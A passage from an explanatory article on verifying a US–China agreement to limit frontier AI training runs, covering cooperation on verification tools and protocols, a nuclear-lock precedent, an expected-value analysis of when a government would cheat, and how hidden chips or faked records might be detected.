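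They considered verification methods one of the two most suitable areas for cooperation. Confirming how much compute a training run used doesn't make the model any better, and the two sides can restrict what the checks reveal. The main risks are that scientists learn about each other's hardware or secretly build in a flaw that lets their own country cheat later. Developing the tools in public and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw would reduce the second risk.

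The other suitable area was shared protocols, including safety procedures, standards for protecting model weights, and a common definition of an AI incident, which the US–China channel still lacks. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, so there is little to steal. Governments may still try to shape them to favour their own companies.

Bucknall and colleagues were more cautious about shared infrastructure and evaluations. A computing cluster for safety research could also train dangerous models. Evaluators look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own. Testing a model's hacking ability may also require details of the networks it could attack. These objections are weaker for some evaluations, such as tests for false or biased answers. The paper uses "suitable" to mean less risky than other areas, and does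 not try to measure the benefits.

The United States set a precedent for sharing safety technology with an enemy in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and both countries were safer if neither had an accident.

Some cooperation on verification has begun outside government. On 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper on what the United States and China could verify and the limits on doing so (Shih, Song and colleagues, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*). The American think tank IFP has recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

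### When cheating pays

How reliable the checking must be depends on how much a government expects to gain by cheating. Suppose a government gains 20 from a successful secret training run and loses 30 if it is caught, mainly because its rival would abandon the agreement and start racing. If *p* is the chance of being caught, cheating has an expected value of 20(1 − *p*) − 30*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds 40%. Even a system that missed half of all secret runs would then be enough. But if leaders believe the run would give them lasting dominance, worth 1,000, cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of being caught is above about 97%.

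The 95% chance of detection from the sampling calculation would therefore deter the first government but not the second. It also applies only to false records. A careful cheater would choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, which is probably hidden chips. If purchase records, electricity data and whistleblowers each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a hidden site, the chance that at least one would do so would be 66%. In practice they would not be fully independent, because putting the site on a military base with its own power supply would weaken all three.

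Verification also depends on how difficult and expensive cheating is. Hiding 10,000 chips would require buying them through intermediaries, supplying 10 MW of power discreetly and trusting everyone who works at the site. Faking training records could cost more than the original training, and Shavit wants any method to make forgery as expensive as possible. Checks also burden honest governments, because chips must pause to save fingerprints and owners must store enormous records. Shavit notes that companies would accept a 1% increase in the cost of training much more readily than a 20% increase.

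No system would catch everything. Defending a nuclear missile treaty in 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz said, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," but argued that the treaty's successive layers of checks were enough. Inspectors who find an illegal missile can have it destroyed, but a government caught a month after finishing an illegal training run may already have copied the model. Inspectors would therefore have to catch the run while it was under way. To help them do so, the two governments could require records for every run above 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the limit. In the running example, the 100,000 chips would pass that level on the third day, leaving almost four weeks to investigate before the run broke the limit.
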